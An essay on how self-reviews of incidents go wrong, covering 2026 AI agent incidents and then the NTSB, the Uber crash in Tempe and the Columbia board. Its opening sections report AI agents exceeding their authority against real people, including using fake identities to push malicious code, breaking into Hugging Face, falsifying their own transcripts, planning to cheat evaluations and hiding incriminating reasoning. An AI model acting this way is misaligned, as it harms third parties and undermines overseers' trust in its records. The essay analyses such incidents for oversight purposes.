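# After-action reviews of AI incidents: making them credible when overseers review themselves

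## What an after-action review is for and how it goes wrong

An after-action review is a structured account of what happened in an incident, why it happened and what should change. Accident boards write them about plane crashes, regulators about failed banks, and software companies about outages. In 2026 AI developers and testers wrote several about AI systems that had acted outside their instructions. The organisation that writes the review often made some of the decisions it has to judge.

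In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models before their release, gave several models a hacking exercise and let them use the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the AI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, it invented false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. AISI investigated the incident and wrote the report itself. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI conceded that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". Both statements may be true, but "to some degree" could mean a little or nearly all, and AISI chose that phrase to describe the effect of settings it had also chosen. CyberScoop, a computer security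 news site, noted that the report was unsigned.

An overseer is a body with a duty to prevent the harm, such as AISI, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a developer's own safety staff. A self-review is a review run by an organisation whose own decisions may have contributed to the incident. Its typical fault is self-exoneration, which means playing down the reviewer's own part, whether deliberately or not.

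### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The log of its run is called a transcript. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and this text, called the chain of thought, is part of the transcript if the developer keeps it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued that investigators need such records to trace the sequence of causes behind an incident. They cited an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat in an evaluation.

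These records have limits, though. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for incriminating thoughts can lead it to hide them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers found that some of the agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

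A transcript also records only what the agent did. Reviewers need emails, risk registers and people's memories to learn why staff left the internet open, who approved it and whether anyone objected. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) want organisations to preserve this organisational context along with the technical logs. Without it, even a self-review that covers the agent exhaustively can leave out nearly everything about the overseer.

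Lawmakers do not agree on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act mostly covers harm that has already happened, while California's law also covers some cases where a model raises the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents, so a similar case in the EU would probably not count as a "serious incident".

### Three jobs that get in each other's way

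People want to learn from a review, so that the same thing does not happen again. They want it to assign responsibility. They also want reassurance that somebody has the matter in hand. (Longer lists exist. Geoffrey Howe, a former British foreign secretary, gave a parliamentary committee six functions in 2004, among them catharsis and the government's own political ends, according to agendaNi's *Intricacies of inquiry*.)

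A review may aim to learn from an incident, assign responsibility for it, or reassure people. McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) write in *Public inquiries* that such aims are "not always compatible". Suppose an engineer saw a warning and took it for noise. Reviewers who want to learn need the engineer to admit this, because the remedy may be a clearer warning. But if reviewers use the admission to assign blame, the next engineer will be slower to admit anything. Reassurance favours a quick report with a firm conclusion, while an honest attempt to learn may leave the causes in doubt.

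Chairs of British public inquiries tell witnesses that the purpose is to find causes, not to settle guilt. But *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 pieces of research, reports that inquiries still name the people who contributed to what went wrong, and that witnesses have found the process adversarial. McKee and colleagues blame ministers for not choosing between aims at the start. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry has to produce both a factual narrative and lessons for the next pandemic. The narrative alone covers three topics with 37 sub-clauses, and when McKee and colleagues wrote, nobody expected the final report before 2027.

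Some countries separate preventing future incidents from assigning blame. Dutch law gives the Dutch Safety Board the sole purpose of preventing recurrences or limiting their consequences. In Canada, an inquiry into contaminated drinking water at Walkerton covered the incident and the blame in one part and future water safety in another. Separation seems sensible, but the case for it rests mostly on comparisons between countries. Goodwin and colleagues found only two studies that examined an inquiry from the inside.

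### Who does the reviewing

A standing independent board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board or the Dutch Safety Board, exists before the accident happens. It has staff, legal powers and a reputation that does not depend on any single case.

A commission forms after a disaster, as one did when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. It can recruit people with no ties to the organisation under review, but somebody has to choose them. In the UK, a minister chooses them and sets the scope (the dates, systems and questions that the review may examine), even when a government department is under investigation.

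A regulator may also review itself, as the US Federal Reserve did after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. It has the files and knows where to look, but it also has the strongest motive to overlook its own failures. AISI's report is similar to this kind of review, although AISI is a testing body rather than a regulator.

AI developers adopted the practice of writing postmortems from software engineering. In a blameless postmortem, the company looks for causes in systems and conditions and does not punish people who describe their own errors. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is the company's account of its own incident. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. That is better than no check, but OpenAI chose the advisers itself.

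### Exoneration without a false sentence

Some organisations lie, as when police officers changed witness statements after the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster. But a careful self-review can mislead just as well using only true statements, and this is harder to catch.

The easiest way for a review to go wrong is to have too narrow a scope. The outside researchers on the Hugging Face incident came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI set the period they reviewed, June 26 to July 13, and nearly every transcript they read came from its last week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues disclosed these limits, to their credit, but the review still lacked the excluded material. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Blumenthal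 (2026) pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had since found on an abandoned German website. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left them there over several weeks. Blumenthal is not neutral, since he is promoting a bill for mandatory audits, but the question of why the investigators got such a short period is fair.

A late start date can have a similar effect on the story a review tells. Goodwin and colleagues cite research on how different start and end points change the way the same events look. An account of AISI's incident could start at any of three points. If it starts with the security alert on the morning of July 28, it is a story of containment within about an hour. If it starts on July 25, when the behaviour began, it is a story of agents going uncontained for three days. If it starts with the decision to allow internet access, made when models were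 weaker, it is about why nobody revisited that decision. AISI published all three facts and admitted that it had not reconsidered the decision quickly enough, but a less forthcoming overseer could have reported only the alert and the quick containment.

Then there is blame that lands on somebody else:

- A contractor. Developers hire private firms to test their models, and when a test goes wrong each side publishes its own account. The testing firm Irregular held back its report, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, until its customers had commented publicly. OpenAI, for its part, promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access in outside tests, which suggests that the client has a say in those settings. A review that stops at the contractor's mistake would miss this.
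- A predecessor. New managers can truthfully write that the old ones set the policy. They may leave out how long they kept it.
- A missing legal power. AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out. This is a real gap. But AISI needed no statute to restrict its own agents' internet access. The test for any such excuse is whether the power would have changed the decision.

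Omitting warnings is worse, because readers can't tell that anything is missing. Blumenthal's letter includes a quote from *Time* in which an OpenAI employee said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal asks for a list of those incidents and any recommendations from OpenAI's safety committee that the company rejected. Every self-review ought to include both, even if nobody requests them.

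Finally, an overseer can make recommendations that nobody has to answer. These look like reform when they are published, but they don't require anyone to change anything. Even British inquiries, which outsiders run, have a poor record. McKee and colleagues report that the responsible bodies had adopted only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations made by 29 inquiries since 1994. Governments have no duty to act on them. *Lord Bichard* (Allott, 2025) reports that Lord Norton, a member of the House of Lords, complained in 2025 that there was not even a way to monitor what became of them.

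### Judging decisions, and getting people to talk

An outsider with no stake can also misjudge an incident. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge that it was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when someone made it. Calling AISI's internet setting reckless just because an agent then went after real people would be outcome bias, and so would calling it harmless because an alert maintainer refused the code. Self-reviewers can also invoke hindsight bias to defend themselves. Their standard defence is that "nobody could have foreseen this", which is sometimes correct. The only way to check is to ask the people involved what they knew at the time.

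The people who know the most about an incident also have the most to lose by talking. The engineer who set the permissions can explain them better than anyone, but may lose a job or face a lawsuit for doing so. The public reasonably wants openness, but openness makes this problem worse. Goodwin and colleagues note that witnesses may speak less candidly when an inquiry puts transparency ahead of anonymity, and that whistleblowers risk retribution.

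Companies face the same calculation, and it affects their reviewers. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this influenced their judgment calls on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any reviewer whose access depends on an invitation, and who hopes to be invited again, is under the same pressure.

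One remedy is to compel officials to be candid. A British bill, which was before parliament when McKee and colleagues wrote in December 2025, would require officials to be candid with inquiries or face criminal charges. Another remedy is to protect people who testify, through laws that keep their testimony out of lawsuits and disciplinary hearings.

### Six questions to ask of any review

Most of these faults come to light when a reader asks who held which power over the review.

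| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Someone with no stake in the findings. Any reviewer who has a stake withdraws (recusal). | The head of the organisation under review picks subordinates. |
| Who sets the scope? | The reviewers can follow causes back in time and up the hierarchy. | The organisation fixes the dates and topics, and its own earlier decisions fall outside. |
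| Who controls the evidence? | The reviewers get complete records and question staff directly. | The organisation selects what they see. |
| Who can edit the report? | The organisation may correct errors and ask to remove real secrets. The reviewers decide, and mark each cut. | The organisation can cut what it likes, and readers never learn that it did. |
| What protects witnesses? | A rule, known beforehand, that spares honest error and punishes recklessness and concealment (a just culture). | A manager's assurance, or nothing. |
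| Who must answer the recommendations? | A named body replies in public by a set date, and someone else checks the work. | Nobody, or the organisation marks its own work. |

Appointing a formally independent reviewer may not be enough to make a review credible. A British inquiry into child sexual abuse, set up in 2014, lost its first two chairs within months after victims objected to their links with former politicians.

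According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR has said that outside investigators of an AI incident need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Some developers are moving in this direction. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. Such access lets reviewers see a great deal, but a company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

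In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. In return, the researchers stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Other reviewers could usefully copy this statement, but its value depends on their willingness to withhold it when it would be false.

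In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI announced that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work. AISI both set the conditions for restarting and announced that it had met them, though it may well have done everything it described. By contrast, Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the inquiry into infected blood given to British patients, kept the inquiry open after its final report to watch what ministers did, rather than rely on the government's assurance.

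## The US National Transportation Safety Board: an investigator that does not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and selected accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, alongside the agencies that write and enforce transport safety rules, and moved it out of the department in 1974. If a crash pointed to failings in the department's rules or inspections, investigators who worked there would have had to criticise their own employer. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that only an agency "totally separate and independent" from all others could do the job properly.

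The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one political party. Congress sets the board's budget separately, so the transport secretary does not control it, though the president proposes the figure. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board asked for $145 million in running costs, enough for 445 staff. Retirements and a federal hiring freeze had left it with 416 in September 2025.

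The board cannot write safety rules or punish anyone who breaks them. This limits what it can achieve, but it also means the board never has to investigate a crash that happened under its own rules. It does have some role in enforcement, because it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against whom regulators have taken action. The 1974 law also lets it evaluate how well other agencies, including regulators, do their safety work, and it doesn't need their permission.

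The board is independent of the transport department but not of the president, who appoints both its members and the transport secretary. President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025. In March 2026 the administration fired another member, Todd Inman, who had been a public face of the board's investigation into a midair collision near Washington, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which Inman denies, according to Transport Topics' *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*. That June the Supreme Court let presidents remove members of independent agencies at will, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A judge then upheld Brown's removal, according to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects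 Racial Discrimination Claim* (Moore, 2026), published by the conservative site RedState. There is no public evidence that either dismissal was an attempt to change a finding. But the members who judge the president's own transport department now know that the president can dismiss them.

### How an investigation runs

The board has investigators on call at all hours, and in 2025 they went to 242 accidents and other events in the United States. A lead investigator divides the work among groups, each covering a subject such as air traffic control or human performance. The investigation of the January 2025 collision near Washington had 13 groups, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an account by the pilots' union.

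The board has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents a year, so it cannot employ an expert on every aircraft and pipeline. Under its party system, companies, unions and agencies with useful expertise may become parties to an investigation and send specialists, who report to the board while they work on it. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the board chooses all the parties except the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, which is automatically a party by law. Parties may not send anyone in a legal or litigation job.

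Each group's chair prepares a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before it goes into a public docket. The docket on the Washington collision contained more than 19,000 pages (NTSB, 2026). In some major cases the board also questions witnesses at a public hearing. The collision hearing lasted 33 hours over three days.

After that, the parties take no part in the analysis or the writing. They may submit their own view of the cause and proposed recommendations, but these go into the public docket, so a party can correct a fact but can't soften a conclusion in private. The board members debate the report at a public meeting and vote on the findings, the recommendations and the probable cause, which is a short statement of why the accident happened. Parties and bereaved families can watch but can't talk to the members. The board can change what investigators propose. Investigators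 brought 48 proposed recommendations on the collision to the meeting, according to a CNN report on the site of KTVZ, and the board approved 50.

The board sends its recommendations to whoever could act on them, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or the Army. The transport secretary has 90 days by law to reply in writing, and must give reasons for any refusal. The board grades each reply, using labels such as "Open—Acceptable Response" and "Closed—Unacceptable Action", and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. By its own count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. British public inquiries have no comparable record. But the 82% excludes open recommendations, and a regulator can leave one open for years.

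### What a court may not hear

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of a board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over anything the report mentions. If a jury could read the board's finding of probable cause, every party would have a reason to fight over its wording, and the board would in effect be deciding who pays damages.

The ban covers only the board's conclusions. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* (2025) explains that lawyers can obtain the factual material and argue that the accident had a different cause from the one the board chose. Bereaved families cannot use the most authoritative account of the crash, but they can still use the evidence behind it, which seems a fair compromise.

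This statutory section gives witnesses only limited protection. What an engineer tells investigators may appear in the public docket, where opposing lawyers can find it. The section applies only to suits for damages, so it does not protect witnesses from prosecution or stop employers from firing them for talking to investigators.

### The collision over the Potomac

At 8:48 pm on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a charted route down the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on a runway whose approach crossed that route. A helicopter flying along the east bank at the route's maximum altitude would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

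The FAA charts helicopter routes, employs air traffic controllers and regulates airlines, so it was a party to an investigation of its own conduct in the midair collision over the Potomac River. The board still faulted the FAA, and its probable cause began with the agency's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path", as quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The board also cited the workload in the control tower and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about instrument errors, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board made 74 findings. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army.

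Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, gave the Senate the report's analysis in full. A good deal of it concerns data and warnings that the FAA already held, as Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, laid out:

- Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters in which a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane.
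- Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes there.
- An FAA system designed to pick out risky encounters automatically flagged 874 in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near midair collision.
- After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving the helicopter route or removing the stretch beside the airport. Members remembered getting no explanation of why the FAA did neither.
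- The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, to warn pilots. The FAA refused because it used that term for movements on the ground.
- FAA rules required a review of the helicopter charts every year. The agency could not produce a record of any.

The FAA's rejection of the controllers' proposals reflects worse on it than its failure to count close encounters. Controllers responsible for separating the aircraft had described the danger in writing and suggested a remedy years before the crash, and their superiors turned it down. The agency had not used the radar data to count close encounters before the crash, so perhaps nobody there knew the figure of 348, and judging the FAA as if it had known would be hindsight bias.

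The board did not blame the FAA for everything. It found that the tower had enough staff that night, so a shortage did not force the supervisor to give one controller both the helicopters and the airplanes. It also found that the helicopter's failure to broadcast its position by the standard system, which featured heavily in the political argument, did not contribute to the crash, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet lacked the equipment to receive the broadcast.

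Getting evidence out of the FAA was harder than the party system would suggest. Homendy testified that on "numerous occasions" the agency gave incomplete answers or failed to hand over information, in some cases after agreeing to. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. At the hearing, the board had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. Every organisation there promised, at the board's request, not to retaliate against witnesses. Controllers told the board that they were comfortable reporting safety problems through the FAA's confidential system, so people were much more willing to report a hazard through a protected channel than to describe their managers to an investigator.

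The board depended on the FAA, the agency it was investigating, to test the controllers for alcohol. Transport department rules call for these tests within two hours of a fatal accident where possible. The FAA took almost three and a half hours to decide that the rule applied, then skipped the alcohol tests and did the drug tests the next day. The board saw no sign that anyone had been drinking, but it therefore had no test results to rule it out.

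### Fifty recommendations and two bills

The board can move quickly when the regulator agrees with it. In March 2025, within six weeks of the collision, it published urgent recommendations to close the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport whenever jets were using the crossing runway, and to find an alternative route. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts. The board graded the FAA's response "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action".

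Its main technical recommendation has taken far longer. With exemptions for the military, aircraft near busy airports already have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. They don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the aircraft around them. In a simulation of the Washington collision, ADS-B In gave the jet's crew a first warning 59 seconds before impact. The real crew's first warning, the words "Traffic, traffic", came about 20 seconds before impact.

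The board had recommended ADS-B In several times over two decades. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied to one of these recommendations that its existing requirements were adequate. That recommendation followed a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska and concerned smaller passenger operators, so the airliner would not necessarily have carried the equipment even if the FAA had agreed.

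The board cannot compel anyone, so the argument moved to Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Some House members objected to the cost for private pilots. Homendy answered that portable receivers start at about $400 and that fitting an airliner costs around $50,000, the Eno Center for Transportation reported. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure.

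Leaders of two House committees proposed their own bill, the ALERT Act. It left the standards for ADS-B to the FAA and gave the military more exemptions, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The four serving board members wrote that they could not support it. A month later, after meeting the bill's sponsors, the board announced in *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the revised text would address its recommendations. By July there was still no law. Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that "we are no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps.

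The Army finished investigating its own part in the crash in May, but the report became public only in October, when the victims' families obtained a copy and shared it. It found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" and recommended ADS-B In receivers for Army flights over dense urban areas. That was less than the Senate wanted, but it weakened the military's case against the equipment. Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reported that negotiators settled the civilian terms in November, with the military ones still open. On December 7 they announced a full compromise that would require ADS-B In on military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify for the exemption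 from broadcasting, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the compromise.

The board benefits from being unable to give orders. If it made the rules, it would have to weigh their costs, as the FAA does, and would sooner or later have to investigate a crash that its own rules had allowed. Congress removed that conflict in 1974. Because the board only gives advice, it can recommend whatever it thinks safest. Homendy answered the objection about cost partly by calling human life "priceless", which is reasonable for an investigator to say, but no one could regulate on that basis. The drawback is delay, during which much depends on outsiders. In this case the families of the dead went to the Capitol repeatedly, but most incidents do not produce a group like that.

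### The automated car in Tempe

The board has also investigated software. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, with the job of taking over if the system made a mistake. From Uber's own logs, investigators could reconstruct what the software had registered, almost to the tenth of a second:

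| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classed it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classed it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classed it as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classed it as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around it |
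| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not work out that something was moving steadily across the road. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had deliberately programmed the one-second delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact, so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms. They had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving. The operator had been looking down at a phone and grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

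The board investigated the company as well as the car's logs, which alone would have yielded only a list of software bugs. In its November 2019 report, the board found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Some months before the crash, the unit had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It forbade operators to use their phones and had cameras pointed at them, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The board attributed all this to an inadequate safety culture.

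The board also examined the overseers. Arizona had welcomed automated vehicle testing without requiring developers to apply for approval or show how they would keep people safe. The board listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes and recommended that Arizona require an application, with a safety plan, before allowing tests. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had asked developers to assess their own safety, but they could decline, and it did not evaluate the assessments it received. The board recommended making these assessments compulsory and having the regulator evaluate them. Neither body had asked for this scrutiny, and it is hard to imagine either commissioning a review that reached the same conclusions.

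The weak point is the order in which the board listed the causes. It named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause, then listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, followed by Arizona's. Yet the board also found that people grow inattentive when they monitor a machine that nearly always works, and that Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed, so such a failure was likely. Anyone who read only the first sentence would blame the operator. The legal outcome was similar. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Safety in the Skies*, a study by the research institute RAND (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), had already recommended "a more expansive statement of causation".

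### Parties with something to lose

That study came about because Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, wanted an outside view of the party system, in which manufacturers and airlines that may face enormous lawsuits over a crash also supply many of the people who investigate it. Lebow and colleagues concluded that the arrangement "works well under most circumstances", despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or its reputation. They were at least as worried about the board itself, whose staff lacked training, equipment and proper control of information. Investigators who can't recognize an evasive answer will depend on the parties, however strict the rules are.

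Defenders of the system argue that the conflicts cancel out, since each party has a reason to expose the others. Critics reply that the board has too little authority to make companies disclose incriminating information. Salon (1999) set out both positions while RAND was conducting its study, and both are still held. The defence is plausible when the parties are rivals. After a plane crash, the airline would like to blame the manufacturer, the manufacturer would like to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union would dispute that. The defence is less plausible when a single company built the system and holds the logs, as Uber did. An AI developer would often be in the same position, which is a problem for proposals to copy the board for AI.

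The board can penalize parties that misbehave. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. That June, while the investigation was still open, Boeing gave reporters details that the board had not released and speculated about the cause. The board let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the coming hearing. A year later the board found that the panel had come off because Boeing had failed to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory staff, and that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed. Boeing's specialists had taken part in the investigation for months, but their involvement does not seem to have made the board's findings more lenient.

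The FAA is in a stronger position than Boeing was, because the law, rather than the board, gives it a place in investigations. When the FAA gave incomplete answers about the Washington collision, the board said so in its report.

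## The Columbia board and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission: reviewers appointed after the disaster

The US had no standing board to investigate the loss of a space shuttle or the collapse of a banking system, so in both cases the government had to appoint reviewers afterward. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the break-up of a shuttle in 2003. The head of NASA, the agency under investigation, had appointed the board's chair, yet its account became the accepted one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which examined the financial collapse of 2008, could not include serving officials. It ended with three rival explanations and a vote along party lines.

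### A board that NASA set up

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on the morning of February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 90 minutes after controllers lost contact, NASA activated an investigation board, following a contingency plan it had written after losing Challenger in 1986. The plan gave seven seats to whoever held certain jobs, such as the Air Force's chief of safety and the FAA's head of accident investigation. One seat was for a senior NASA manager with no connection to the mission. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose the chair, retired admiral Harold Gehman, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA also supplied the board's lawyer, its administrators and two non-voting members, one of whom was NASA's own head of safety.

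Congress objected within days. Many board members had close ties to NASA and five were in the military, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported, and 16 House Democrats complained to President Bush. NASA revised the charter on February 6. The next day another letter to Bush, published in SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003), called the revision a step in the right direction but not enough. At a joint hearing, Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican, said the charter's words "simply do not guarantee the independence" that O'Keefe and Gehman had promised. O'Keefe then removed anything that might require Gehman to wait for NASA's approval, according to SpaceNews, and dropped the fixed schedule.

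The final charter, which O'Keefe signed on February 18, gave the board its own staff, records and budget. Gehman could appoint new members, and any member could publish a minority report. NASA would receive the report at the same time as Congress, the public and the astronauts' families, so it could not ask for changes first. Five outsiders joined, bringing the board to 13. One was Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had served on the commission that investigated Challenger.

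The new charter left some conflicts of interest in place. Some managers of Columbia's last flight helped run NASA's side of the investigation until Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove them. The two non-voting NASA members went back to their usual jobs. For the first few months, the board kept many of its documents on a NASA-owned system. It then had the Justice Department build a separate system that let the board read NASA's files without giving NASA access to the board's.

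Even so, some 400 NASA engineers supported the board's staff of about 120, and NASA administered the money that paid the outside members. Few people elsewhere could have known the shuttle well enough to replace those engineers. The board therefore had a small team of technical experts decide which of NASA's analyses needed checking and run their own tests where necessary.

### Testimony in confidence

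The board told witnesses that it would keep their statements confidential, as Air Force and Navy safety investigators do, because it feared that people would otherwise hold back. Witnesses did not speak under oath. They signed a transcript, which only the 13 board members and a few authorised staff could read and nobody could obtain under freedom of information law.

Despite its promise of confidentiality, the board would tell NASA and Congress if a statement contained evidence of a crime or wilful negligence. It also left questions of personal blame to them, since a safety investigation did not rule out a separate inquiry. Congress could see everything in the board's files except the confidential statements, which it could see only under a special written agreement.

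This protection was broader than anything the NTSB offers, but outsiders cannot check how well the confidential statements support the findings. The board partly made up for this by holding public hearings and releasing other significant evidence during its investigation.

### From a piece of foam to Congress

The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the front edge of the left wing. The foam made a hole in the panels that protected the wing from heat. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas got in through the hole and melted the wing's supports.

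Many people at NASA found it hard to believe that foam could do this. After the accident, the shuttle programme's manager still discounted it as a probable cause. The board had five separate lines of evidence, including film of the launch, readings from sensors in the wing and the pattern of damage on the recovered wreckage. It then had engineers fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a wing panel from another shuttle, at about 530 miles an hour. The block made a hole roughly 16 inches by 17. An earlier shot had only cracked a different panel. The board wrote that the tests "counteracted the lingering denial" of the other evidence.

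The board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, but foam did so repeatedly on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle landed safely. Engineers and managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. The board called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people treat a departure from the design as acceptable because nothing terrible has happened yet.

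During Columbia's flight, engineers who had seen film of the strike wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They told another group to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but the engineers could hardly establish that need without first seeing them.

Ride heard "echoes" of Challenger in all this, and the board devoted a chapter to them:

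| | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets | Foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle |
| Recent warning | After a cold launch in January 1985, gas reached the backup ring | In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster |
| What engineers wanted | A delay, because the forecast was for extreme cold | Photographs of the wing |
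| How managers responded | They demanded proof that launching was unsafe, and the contractor's managers overruled their engineers | They demanded proof that the pictures were necessary |
| Safety staff | Nobody thought to call them | They attended the meetings and agreed |

The board traced the causes up the hierarchy. NASA had cut safety staff to save money, and those who remained depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. Managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for the next part of the International Space Station. The White House and Congress had set the budgets and policies behind that pressure, and the board told them to take responsibility for their part.

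This part of the board's argument rests on documents, interviews and a comparison of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The board could not test it by experiment, as it had tested the foam strike with a gas gun, and reviewers who look for parallels tend to find some. But several of the parallels were very specific. For example, the Challenger commission had wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to run safety work directly, but in 2003 the office was still limited to policy, advice and budgets.

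### Ten commissioners and 22 topics

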